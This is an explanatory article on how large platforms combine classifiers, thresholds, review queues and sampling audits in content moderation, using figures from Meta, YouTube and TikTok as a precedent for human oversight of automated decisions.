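# Content moderation at scale as a precedent for human oversight of automated decisions

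## How do platforms decide what to remove, and where do people come in?

Content moderation is how online platforms set and enforce rules for what users may post. A platform can remove a post, show it to fewer people, put a warning over it or suspend the account behind it. On the largest platforms, software makes most of these decisions, while people write the rules, train and test the software, review a minority of posts and handle some of the complaints. Moderation therefore offers years of experience with the problem of how people can oversee machine decisions that are far too numerous to check one by one. AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions without a person directing each step, now raise the same problem.

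The volume of content explains this arrangement. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), users produced hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter, and Meta, which owns both services, removed less than 1% of them. If the total was 200 billion, a low reading of "hundreds of billions", reviewing every item for ten seconds would occupy about a million people full time. Meta's entire safety and security team has around 40,000 people, according to its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

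Much of the public evidence exists because of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, platforms must explain each removal to the affected user and report on their moderation, every six months for the largest services. Commission figures reported by Agence Europe attribute 99% of platforms' decisions in the first half of 2025 to their own terms and conditions, not to reports of illegal content.

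### One post through the pipeline

Software wrongly removed an Instagram post that showed the symptoms of breast cancer in eight photographs, five of which included visible nipples. The post was a pink picture with text in Portuguese. The Oversight Board, an independent body of 21 human rights experts that reviews some of Meta's decisions, describes the case in its paper *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*.

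Meta describes two checks that need no judgment about what a post means. Rate limits cap how fast an account can act, which catches bots but would not affect a person posting one picture. Matching then compares the upload with a list of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. The usual technique is hashing, in which software computes a short string of characters from an image or video. A copy yields the same string or a very similar one. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) traces hashing to YouTube's 2007 copyright system and to PhotoDNA, a 2009 tool for finding images of child sexual abuse. A match usually leads straight to removal. Because matching applies an old decision to every new copy, one mistaken entry in the list can take down many posts.

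An original picture matches nothing, so the next step, a classifier, matters more. A classifier is a model that scores how likely an item is to break a particular rule. Engineers train it on examples that people have labelled, and it can detect violations that nobody has seen before. The platform then sets one or more thresholds, which are scores above which the system acts alone or sends the item to a person. Kayyali gives the example of hate speech classifiers that sent a post to a reviewer at lower confidence and removed it automatically only at very high confidence. Meta's software may also demote a post, so that fewer people see it, or do nothing.

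The system classified the breast cancer picture as nudity and removed it. Meta's rules allowed uncovered nipples for educational or medical purposes, but the classifier did not take into account the words "Breast Cancer" at the top of the image. On the Board's advice, Meta improved the detection of such cues without changing its rules. Over 30 days in early 2023, the improvement helped send to human review 2,500 items that the software would previously have removed.

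Posts sent to human reviewers join a queue. At Meta, the queue combines user reports with content flagged by software. The software ranks the queue by severity, how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Reviewers decide whether each post stays up and label any violation with the policy it broke. These labels become training data for the next version of the classifier. Meta now plans to hand more of the review to large language models.

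After removing content, the platform sends the user what the DSA calls a statement of reasons, which must name the legal ground or the term of service behind the decision. The user can then ask for another review. If Meta upholds its decision, the user may be able to appeal to the Oversight Board. In the first half of 2025, Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint from an affected user, across Facebook and Instagram combined. People who reported a post that Meta left up can also complain.

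### Counting the errors

The pipeline can take down content that broke no rule (a wrongful removal, or false positive), as with the breast cancer picture, or leave up content that did break one (a missed violation, or false negative). The Oversight Board's example of a missed violation is a Facebook post in Polish that urged transgender people towards suicide through a picture of a striped curtain and a phrase about curtains that hang themselves. Meta's automated systems missed the coded meaning.

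An invented example of 1,000 posts, 50 of which break a rule, is enough to define the usual measures.

| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 36 | 14 (missed violations) | 50 |
| Breaks no rule | 4 (wrongful removals) | 946 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of removals that were correct, here 36 of 40, or 90%. Recall is the share of all violations that the system caught, here 36 of 50, or 72%. Moving the threshold to improve one lowers the other. If the platform raises the threshold and the system removes only 25 posts, 24 of them correctly, precision rises to 96% but recall falls to 48%, because 26 violations stay up. Better software can improve both. Moving the threshold on the same software only trades one kind of error for the other, and how to balance those errors is a policy question.

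Another measure, accuracy, is the share of all decisions that were right. It can be high even when a system misses many violations. In the table it is 98.2%, but a system that removed nothing would still reach 95%, because 950 of the posts were harmless. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures from the first DSA reports on a common template, which cover the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000 and a recall of 0.52. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.9892 and a recall of 0.0015 for its moderation of user content. Read literally, that recall means YouTube's automated systems missed more than 99.8% of violations, which is hard to believe and more likely reflects how Google defined the term.

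Unlike these measures, prevalence accounts for how often violating posts are seen. It is the share of content views that were views of violating content. Suppose the 1,000 posts drew 100,000 views, and the 14 missed violations drew 150 of them. Prevalence is then 0.15%, about the level Meta gave for violent and graphic content on Facebook at the end of 2025. If one of the 14 had gone viral and drawn 5,000 of the 100,000 views, prevalence would have exceeded 5%, while precision and recall would have stayed the same. This is a good reason for Meta to weigh a post's spread when it orders the review queue.

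The invented example gives all four cells, but a real platform sees only the column totals, 40 removed and 960 left up. To learn how many violations it missed, it must have someone check posts that nobody flagged.

### Three positions for a person

"Human oversight" can describe quite different jobs. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission on AI distinguished between a human in the loop, on the loop and in command. These terms fit content moderation fairly well.

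A reviewer working through the queue is in the loop because they decide each case. Meta manually reviews all notices of illegal content that users submit under the DSA, though it reuses the original decision for duplicate notices.

A person on the loop watches the system run and can intervene. At Meta, engineers monitor how many items each tool acts on, how many users appeal and how often the appeals succeed. If the numbers look abnormal, they may investigate, for instance by sending a sample of the tool's recent results to human reviewers. They mostly watch totals, so a fault has to show up there before anyone acts on it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions one such fault, a bug in the last quarter of 2025 that more than doubled the number of false positives for what the company calls a very brief period.

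Someone in command sets the rules and can switch the system off. Before Meta fully launches a new tool, it runs the tool in a mode that only logs what it would have done, and reviewers check the results against current content. Managers can withdraw a tool that fails later. They can also change the thresholds, as Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did in January 2025 when he announced that the filters would focus on illegal and high-severity violations and would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted by Kayyali). In the table's terms, he chose higher precision and accepted lower recall. His instruction changed the outcome for a very large number of posts without anyone having to look at them.

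A platform can truthfully claim human oversight even when no person examines a given post, so the claim means little unless we know what role people play in the process.

### How many removals happen without a person?

The most recent figures are from TikTok, which removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026. It removed 94.1% of them automatically, with no human review before removal, as the trade site Social Media Today reported from the company's DSA disclosure. The share had been 93.8% in the previous half-year, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and 97.6% of those automated decisions later proved correct by TikTok's own account.

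Those two percentages also appear in the data that Trujillo and colleagues collected, which list TikTok's recall as 0.938 and its precision as 0.976. The precision figure makes sense, but the recall figure looks like a mistake. The share of removals that software carried out doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out every violation that nobody caught. TikTok seems to have entered its automated share in the wrong field, although the match could be a coincidence.

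Automation accounted for about 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025 (19.3 million of 23.8 million), calculated from Meta's report for that period, which is a year older than TikTok's figure. Spam made up nearly half of the removals, and software handled over 99% of it. Without spam, the automated share drops to about 66%. People still decided most removals in the categories where meaning depends on context, at least in that period. The automated share was 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and harassment, and 11% for violence and incitement.

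Meta's definition of automated removal is less clear. The 81% comes from a column headed "removed automation volume", and the note beneath the table does not explain whether this includes, for example, copies of posts that a reviewer had already judged. The DSA also requires platforms to file each statement of reasons in a public database, which has a field for the use of automation. Trujillo and colleagues found that Meta marked none of its decisions there from the second half of 2025 as fully automated, even though its own reports described extensive automation. TikTok marked 91% of its entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as involving no automation, which the researchers considered implausible given how quickly the decisions followed the posts.

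YouTube's figures do not provide a comparable share of automated decisions. Its quarterly enforcement report covers removals that automated means first detected, according to an entry on disinfocode.eu, the website of the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, but a person may have reviewed the video between the flag and the removal. The DSA filings do not settle the question either, because they conflict. YouTube's report listed 29.95 million actions that it took on its own initiative against user content in the second half of 2025, whereas the database held 0.17 million, and the automated share was far higher in the report. A ranking of the three companies by automation would therefore mostly reflect differences in how they report.

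All of these percentages also cover only removals, but leaving a post up is a decision too, and a far more common one. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of uploads, and automated systems took down 152.6 million of them, as relayed in Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies some 35 billion uploads and at most about 23 million removals in which a person had a part. Reviewers also look at posts and leave them up, but the figures don't include these decisions. Even if reviewers left up nine posts for every one they removed, people would have examined less than 1% of uploads. This leaves open what it would mean for people to oversee the rest.

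## Which decisions get a human reviewer?

Because reviewers see so few posts, a platform has to choose which ones to send them. This is called triage, and it typically starts with two thresholds on the classifier's score. Posts below the lower threshold stay up, the software removes posts above the upper one, and posts in between go to a person. Often there are more of these than reviewers can get through, and a priority score then determines which they see first.

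### What the thresholds stand for

Suppose the score is an accurate probability, so 30% of posts scored 0.3 break a rule. A platform can then calculate both thresholds by weighing the harm of a missed violation and of a wrongful removal against the cost of a review. Say managers consider a missed violation as bad as paying for five reviews, and a wrongful removal as bad as paying for ten. Measured in reviews, the expected loss from leaving up a post scored 0.2 is 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the expected loss from removing a post scored 0.9 is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Between those scores, either automatic decision has a higher expected loss than a review. Leaving the post up has a lower expected loss than a review if the score is below 0.2, as does removing it if the score is above 0.9.

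The weights of five and ten are value judgments. If managers decided that a wrongful removal was as bad as 20 reviews, the upper threshold would move to 0.95 without any change to the software. A platform may never write its weights down, but any pair of thresholds implies them.

### A million borderline posts a day

Suppose that 1,000,000 posts a day fall between the thresholds and that reviewers can handle 200,000. If the platform drops from the queue the posts that reviewers can't reach, no one reviews 80% of the borderline posts. If it keeps them all, the backlog grows by 800,000 a day and reaches 5.6 million posts after a week, or 28 days of work. Unless the platform hides posts while they wait, many would reach most of their audience before a reviewer opened them, so a long backlog has in practice the same effect as a decision to leave posts up.

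The effect of moving a threshold depends on what is in the band. These figures are invented:

| Score | Posts a day | Break a rule | Break no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 300,000 | 165,000 | 135,000 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 600,000 | 180,000 | 420,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 425,000 | 575,000 |

Reviewers who start with the highest scores can check every post in the top row and a third of those in the second. If they are always right, and posts in the same row are equally likely to break a rule, they remove 135,000 violations and the other 290,000 stay up.

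Now the platform lowers the upper threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. The software removes the whole top row, including 20,000 harmless posts. Reviewers no longer spend half their day on that row, so they get through twice as much of the second one, and missed violations fall by 55,000, from 290,000 to 235,000. With the weights of ten and five, that reduction outweighs the 20,000 wrongful removals, but it would not if managers thought a wrongful removal three times as bad as a missed violation.

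Raising the upper threshold does the reverse. Suppose another 50,000 posts score between 0.9 and 0.97, and 47,000 of them break a rule. Sending these to reviewers prevents 3,000 wrongful removals, but reviewers then have no time that day for 50,000 posts from the second row, so 27,500 more violations stay up. Meta moved its thresholds in this direction in January 2025.

The lower threshold does not affect outcomes here because reviewers never reach the bottom row. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 would take 600,000 posts out of the queue, which would only make the backlog figures look much better. The threshold would matter if reviewers had time to spare. Lowering it would then let them find more violations, but it would also add some wrongful removals because real reviewers make mistakes. The threshold would also matter if reviewers took posts in order of arrival. They would then find only 85,000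 violations a day with a threshold of 0.2, compared with 122,500 at 0.4.

### Which post comes first

Ranking by likelihood alone would fill the reviewers' day with obvious but trivial cases. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, explain how Meta weighs severity and reach as well, with a quantity called integrity value:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

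Severity is zero for a harmless post and higher for worse violations. The software has to estimate it before the review, and the estimate includes the likelihood that the post is a violation. The constant, which is added to the number of views, keeps grave posts with few viewers from ranking last. For example, suppose spam has a severity of 1 and a threat of violence has a severity of 50 (both numbers are invented). Without the constant, a post that is 90% likely to be spam and will draw 1,000 views scores 900, while a post that is 50% likely to be a threat and will draw 20 views scores 500, so the spam is reviewed first. With a constant of 1,000, the scores become 1,800 and 25,500, and the threat is reviewed first. Someone at Meta has to choose the constant and assign a severity to every type of violation, and these choices affect which posts get reviewers' attention as much as any threshold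 does.

Integrity value also changes as a post spreads. Whenever a reviewer becomes free, Meta's system offers them the post whose value is changing fastest, which favours posts that are about to be widely seen over those that already have been. In December 2021, around 15,000 reviewers handled more than 2 million items a day, or roughly 130 each.

The hard part is estimating severity. Meta has many risk models, some trained classifiers and others simple rules that flag certain phrases. Their scores are not comparable, and their reliability changes as users reword posts to avoid detection. Meta first gave each type of violation a fixed share of the reviewers, then switched to one general model for all types. The system in the 2022 paper instead recalibrates the separate models every five minutes against reviewers' decisions, giving more weight to recent ones.

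Meta helps decide which posts reviewers see with a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing among options when only the chosen one reveals its payoff, as with a row of slot machines. The algorithm adds a bonus to scores based on few reviewer verdicts, so it selects some posts partly to learn from the review. This helped after the final of the European football championship, when users posted racist comments at Black players using emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Meta quickly added a model for posts that combined those emojis with football, and the algorithm used reviewers' verdicts to adjust how much it relied on that model.

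Meta compared the new ranking with the old one over 12 days in August 2021, using about 2.1 million reviews. Integrity value rose by 13% for the same reviewer capacity. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could be close to zero or about twice the 13% estimate. Meta estimated that the old ranking would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year to achieve the same result. Meta dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets partway through because of world events, so the result leaves out the places where conditions were probably changing fastest. Integrity value counts only the harm that reviewers find, so it would not fall if a ranking led to more wrongful removals.

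### Letting the queue move the threshold

Software has to learn which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person, a general problem that computer scientists call learning to defer. The classical version assigns a fixed penalty to each case handed over, like the price of one review in the calculation above. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that the penalty should depend on how busy the reviewers are. With fixed thresholds, a surge of borderline posts causes long delays, and in quiet hours reviewers sit idle while the software makes mistakes they could have caught.

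They also object to using average harm to decide which posts get reviewed. A type of post that is always mildly objectionable scores near the borderline, but a reviewer adds little because the posts are all alike. A reviewer can make more difference with a type that looks harmless on average but includes a few dangerous posts.

Their algorithm makes a provisional decision to keep or remove each post, then sends it to the review queue as long as

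β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected harm per period if the software takes the better of its two options and nobody checks, and ℓ is the number of periods in which people will view the post. Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and β sets the weight given to mistakes relative to delays. For a single type of post with a lifetime of 10,000 periods and an expected harm of 0.5 per period, the formula for β gives 0.01. The algorithm then admits posts until more than 50 are waiting. The threshold for admission changes automatically with the length of the queue.

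Lykouris and Weng measure each rule by its excess loss over a benchmark with the same limited number of reviewers. If the software decides everything, or if every post goes to a person, the excess can grow in proportion to the posts' lifetime. Under their rule it grows no faster than the square root of the lifetime, so making the lifetime 100 times as long raises the limit only tenfold. They prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee slower growth. In one simulation, the number of reviewers fell from nine to two for a fifth of the time. Their rule stayed close to the benchmark, while five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, even though one of them adjusted to changes in arrivals and staffing. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) applies feedback more broadly, to a platform's whole mix of interventions, and reports the lowest losses in two simulated scenarios. Neither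 paper tests its method on a live platform.

Lykouris and Weng also assume that reviewers are always right, which is generous. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 Reddit comments. Having a panel vote on every case would make decisions more consistent but would take far too much time. The paper's system predicts how each moderator would vote and recommends a panel when the predicted votes are split. On a large set of toxicity ratings, using panels for a third of the cases gave about the same consistency as using them for all cases. On a smaller set built around a real Reddit rule, this required panels for 60% of cases, so the time saved may be modest in practice.

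### Deciding in advance where the model may act

All these methods rely on the model's own estimates, which can be badly wrong for material unlike its training data. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested conditional delegation, in which people instead decide in advance which kinds of posts they trust the model to handle, and the model acts only on those. One reason the researchers tried this was that moderators of a Reddit community had asked them to shut down a version of their model that raised too many false alarms there.

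In the experiment, 240 crowdworkers acted as moderators. They searched comments by keyword, looked at how the model classified the results and picked keywords for which they thought it was reliable. The model could then flag a comment only if it classified the comment as toxic and the comment contained one of those keywords. Reddit's moderators already use plain keyword filters, which catch every comment containing a chosen word, even when the swearing is friendly.

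The crowdworkers' rules made the model more precise than it was alone. When the model had been trained on comments from the same source, the combination also beat plain keyword filters. When it had been trained on different data, the rules still improved it, but not enough to make it worth using, because keyword filters alone did better. The experiment took no action on comments without the chosen keywords and did not aim to measure recall, so it provides little evidence about the violations those keywords missed.

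### Reviews also train the classifier

The classifier learns from reviewers' verdicts, so the choice of posts to review affects the quality of later scores. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *TAR on Social Media*, measured this effect using technology-assisted review, a method from civil litigation, where lawyers have to find most of the relevant documents in a huge collection. People label a batch of documents, then the software retrains on the labels and selects the next batch. They simulated this on two public datasets and counted how many items people would have to read to find 80% of the violations.

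Without any ranking, that would mean reviewing 92,590 of the 115,737 Wikipedia comments in one dataset. With a model trained on about 8,000 randomly chosen comments, the average number of reviews fell to about 47,100, including those used for training. It fell to 25,900 when people instead labelled the comments that the model scored highest, and to 21,100 when they labelled those with the least certain scores. High-scoring comments tend to resemble one another, so each further label improves the model less. On the other dataset, from the question-and-answer site ASKfm, both methods required about 28% fewer reviews than random training. Early in training, however, with only 202 labelled comments, choosing the highest scores on Wikipedia required 15% more reviews than choosing at random.

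These savings don't account for the time pressure of a live platform, where posts arrive constantly and do their harm early. More importantly, the researchers could tell when they had reached 80% because every comment in the datasets was already labeled, which isn't true of posts on a platform.

### Confident mistakes stay out of sight

A platform generally learns whether a post broke a rule only if someone reviews it, and the software's scores largely determine which posts get reviewed. This is called the selective labels problem. Banks have it too, since they learn whether an applicant would repay a loan only if they approve it.

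Suppose the platform in the worked example also receives 100 million posts a day that score below 0.2, and leaves them all up. If 0.05% of them break a rule, that adds 50,000 missed violations to the 290,000 in the middle band. If 0.5% do, it adds 500,000, which is more than all the violations in the middle band. The reviewers' records would be the same in both cases, with 200,000 posts examined and 135,000 violations found. Hiring more reviewers would not help as long as they kept working down from the highest scores, because they would have to get through the other 800,000 borderline posts before reaching any of the low-scoring posts.

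The same gap exists above the upper threshold, where software removes posts that no reviewer has seen. Instagram's removal of the breast cancer picture was a mistake of this kind. Users supply some information by reporting posts that stay up and appealing removals. But they report only what they see and object to, so a violation in a group whose members all approve of it may never be reported.

Retraining a moderation system on reviewers' decisions can leave it permanently without data on content they never review. Lykouris and Weng construct an example with text posts, half of them harmful, and videos, 95% of them harmful. The system starts with data on the texts but none on the videos. Videos attract views for a much shorter time, so reviewing a text seems more valuable even on the most generous estimate of what reviewing a video would gain. Reviewers almost certainly never open a video,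 so the system never gets the evidence of harm that would correct it, and it leaves every video up. If its default were to remove unknown material and 95% of the videos were harmless, it would take them all down.

Lykouris and Weng's remedy is to reserve one place at the front of the queue for a type of post that the system can't yet classify with confidence. In their simulation, this was enough for the system to identify the videos as harmful early on. Meta's bandit algorithm is also designed to learn from uncertain posts, but Lykouris and Weng compare its approach to the one that fails in their example, while acknowledging that Meta's system does not depend on their simplified assumptions. The algorithm is also limited to ranking posts that Meta's risk models have flagged, so it misses any kind of violation that none of those models detects.

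Reviewing posts outside the flagged set removes fewer violations. If the platform in the example moved 2,000 of its 200,000 daily reviews from the middle band to randomly chosen posts scored below 0.2, it would leave up about 1,100 more violations in the middle band and find about ten among the low-scoring posts, or only one if the lower rate were true. A manager who judges reviewers by the violations they remove would cancel those 2,000 reviews, although the platform could learn which rate is right only from them.

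## What can a sample reveal about decisions nobody reviewed?

Those 2,000 reviews would be a small sampling audit, in which people re-examine randomly chosen decisions to estimate the error rate across all decisions. Random choice avoids the selective labels problem because the software's scores no longer determine which posts a person sees. The platform learns roughly how many decisions were wrong, but it can correct only the mistakes in the sample.

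### How Meta and YouTube draw their samples

Meta estimates precision by taking a sample of the posts it has acted on and having people label each one again. The estimate is the share they label as violating. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the measure covers most enforcement actions on Facebook and Instagram. It combines decisions by software with decisions by reviewers, so it can't show which of the two makes more mistakes.

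To estimate prevalence, Meta samples views instead of posts, so a post with a million views is far more likely to be sampled than a post with ten. The sample covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but not private messages. For some kinds of violation, Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find them, such as in Groups if they are more common there than in the main feed. It then weights the results to correct for this.

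YouTube's equivalent of prevalence is the violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how YouTube estimates it. A classifier gives each video a score between 0 and 1. YouTube divides all views into five strata, four for ranges of the score and one for videos that have no score yet, such as very recent uploads. Every day it draws random views from each stratum, thousands in total, and trained reviewers judge the videos. It adjusts the number drawn from each stratum daily, using the violation rates of the previous 90 days. To calculate the overall rate, it weights each stratum's result by that stratum's share of all views. It waits 14 days after a quarter ends before doing this calculation, to allow time to correct reviewers' mistakes.

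Google's *Transparency Report* puts the rate at 0.63% to 0.72% for the last quarter of 2017 and at 0.08% to 0.09% for the last quarter of 2024.

### How large the sample has to be

Ranges like these are confidence intervals. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% interval for a proportion is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share found in the sample and n is the number of items sampled. If a platform repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

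If reviewers check a random sample of 1,000 removals and find 900 correct, estimated precision is 90%. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.0095, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the total number of removals, so as long as the sample is a small part of that total, 1,000 reviews are as informative about a billion removals as about a million. This makes sampling feasible when there are too many removals to check them all.

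Measuring prevalence takes far more work because violating views are so rare. To measure a prevalence of 0.08% to within 0.01 percentage points, a platform needs to sample about 307,000 views, of which only about 246 would be of violating content. One person reviewing roughly 130 items a day, the pace of Meta's reviewers in 2021, would need about 2,400 days to get through them. Halving the margin of error would require a sample four times as large.

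The formula breaks down when reviewers find no violations, because it then gives a margin of zero. In that case, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the violation rate at about 3/n, where n is the number of cases reviewed. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no violations in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n when n is large.

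In the triage queue example, the platform left up 100 million low-scoring posts a day without knowing whether 0.05% or 0.5% of them broke a rule. If reviewers checked 2,000 of these posts at random and found no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.15%. This would rule out the 0.5% rate, at which fewer than one in 20,000 such samples would contain no violations. The 0.05% rate would remain plausible, since more than a third of samples at that rate would contain none. The platform could still be missing as many as 150,000 violations a day.

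Meta publishes upper bounds on the prevalence of rare violations. Its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) puts the prevalence of terrorist propaganda on Facebook at the end of 2021 at no more than 0.05% of views. A simple random sample of 6,000 views with no violations would support that claim. The bound is consistent with up to 500,000 views of terrorist propaganda per billion views. Meta warns that changes of a few hundredths of a percentage point in these bounds may not be meaningful.

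### Putting the labels where they help most

Stratified sampling reduces the number of reviews YouTube needs. Barnett illustrates this with an invented population of views and a daily sample of 4,000, which he divides among the strata by YouTube's method.

| Stratum | Share of all views | Violating share | Views sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 |
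| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

The overall violation rate is 0.20%. High-risk views make up 1% of all views but 6.4% of the sample, because results vary more in that stratum, so each extra label there removes more uncertainty. The lowest-risk stratum still gets over half of the sample. Its violation rate is tiny, but the stratum is so large that it accounts for a fifth of all violating views.

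Barnett calculates a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points for the daily estimate. A simple random sample would need about 6,900 views to be as precise. The 95% margin for a single day is about 0.11 points on a rate of 0.20%, so one day's figure is nearly useless by itself. Averaging 91 such days shrinks the margin to about 0.011 points, which is consistent with the 0.010 that YouTube reported for the first quarter of 2021.

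Neither precision nor prevalence gives recall, which also requires an estimate of the violations among the posts that stayed up. *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, by Wei, Zufall and Jia, tested how much work a platform would need to do to make that estimate. It used 1.7 million comments from news sites that people had already labelled for toxicity, so the true recall was known. A filter built from ten keywords stood in for a moderation system. The filter removed 57,000 comments, 58% of which were toxic. Its accuracy was almost 95%, but it caught only 33% of all the toxic comments.

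The researchers then treated the labels as hidden and counted how many they would have to reveal to estimate the toxic share of the remaining comments. They wanted an estimate within a fifth of the true share, 4.1%, which would place recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. They used another model's scores to divide the comments into strata of equal size, labelled a few from each as a pilot, and spent most of the remaining labels on the strata with the most mixed pilot results. The best designs reduced the number of labels needed by up to half compared with simple random sampling, while the worst saved none. A poor scoring model reduces the savings but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still decide whether each sampled comment is toxic.

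On a real platform, missed violations are usually much rarer than 4.1%. At a rate of one in 1,000, the formula above gives a simple random sample of about 96,000 posts for the same relative margin. Stratifying the sample might reduce that number, but Wei and colleagues found that adding more strata stopped helping at low rates because each pilot sample contained too few violations to show how to divide the remaining labels among the strata. A company with Meta's staff could review a sample of this size a few times a year, but a small platform probably could not.

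### One removal in ten

Before Meta published its precision, it reported only relative improvements. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a cut of more than 75% in enforcement mistakes in the United States since the company began trying to reduce them. This figure is hard to interpret without a starting level. Meta could have achieved the same cut by removing 75% fewer posts, even if the share of removals that were mistakes stayed the same.

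The first global figures, for the third quarter of 2025, were more useful. Meta estimated precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). On Instagram, that would mean wrongful removals fell from as many as 13 in every 100 to about eight. The change on Facebook could be noise if the samples were around 1,000 removals. Meta's summaries give neither sample sizes nor confidence intervals.

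Meta also expressed the 2025 errors as a share of all content produced on the two services, less than 0.1% of which was removed by mistake. Both figures can be true. If users produce 100,000 posts and the platform removes 500, 50 of them wrongly, then one removal in ten is a mistake, but only 0.05% of all posts are removed by mistake. The second figure is low mostly because the platform removes so little. Meta removed less than 1% of content that quarter, so the share wrongly removed would have been below 1% even if every removal had been a mistake. The relevant measure of how well a system makes removal decisions is the share of removals that are mistakes, which was one in ten.

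The absolute number of mistakes is large. *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Nightingale's article on the news site The Post Millennial, relays Meta's counts for the same quarter of more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. If those second-hand counts are right, Meta made more than 570,000 wrongful removals a day.

Meta's higher thresholds since January 2025 would raise precision by themselves, so these figures need not reflect better software.

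### What the margin of error leaves out

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for mistakes by the people labelling the sample, and a bigger sample doesn't correct those mistakes. If labellers misjudge 5% of violating posts and 5% of non-violating posts, a true precision of 90% comes out as 86%.

Prevalence is much more sensitive to such mistakes because nearly all sampled views are harmless. Suppose true prevalence is 0.08%, and labellers catch every violation but mistake one harmless view in 1,000 for a violation. Measured prevalence is then 0.18%, more than double the true figure.

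Having more than one person review each sampled item can reduce errors. In 2022, Meta wrote that at least two people reviewed every item in its prevalence samples and that a third decided when they disagreed. If each person independently errs 5% of the time, this procedure reduces the error rate to 0.7%. In its 2025 description of precision, Meta wrote only that two people "may" review a sample. Mistakes are also not always independent, since reviewers with the same training may all misread a vague rule in the same way.

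Changes in reviewer training have affected Meta's prevalence figures. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and new workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples. The intervals do not overlap, so anyone considering only sampling error would conclude that users were seeing more nudity. If the new labels are more accurate, the old figure was probably too low by about a third. Meta had given the same explanation for several increases in the previous quarter.

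The rules can change too. When YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, its violative view rate rose slightly, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*. A much larger change came in 2021, when the rate fell from about 0.20% in the second quarter to about 0.10% in the third. Sampling error can't explain a drop that large, but the series alone doesn't show whether YouTube got better at removing videos or changed how it measured the rate. Long-run comparisons, including the apparent fall since 2017, are therefore less certain than the narrow ranges suggest.

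#### Short failures and small groups

An average over three months can also hide a brief failure. Meta did not say exactly how long the bug that more than doubled its false positives in late 2025 lasted. If it had lasted one week out of 13, with precision otherwise at 90%, quarterly precision would have fallen only to 89.3%. Reviewers could not distinguish that drop from chance with a quarterly sample of 1,000 removals. Splitting the sample by week would leave 77 removals for each, with a margin of error of nearly seven points. Precision in the bad week would be about eight points lower than usual, which reviewers might notice but could just as easily put down to chance. To catch such failures quickly, a platform needs larger and more frequent samples, or other warning signs such as a sudden rise in removals.

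An average can also hide errors that affect small groups of users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, cites internal Meta documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen as showing that software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts the software deleted as terrorist content were nonviolent, a precision of 23%. The literal reading, that it deleted most nonviolent Arabic posts, can't be right. EFF gives no sample size or method, and it dates the leak to 2020, although Haugen's disclosures came in 2021. The figure should be treated as an unconfirmed report about one tool at one time, not as a general error rate for Arabic.

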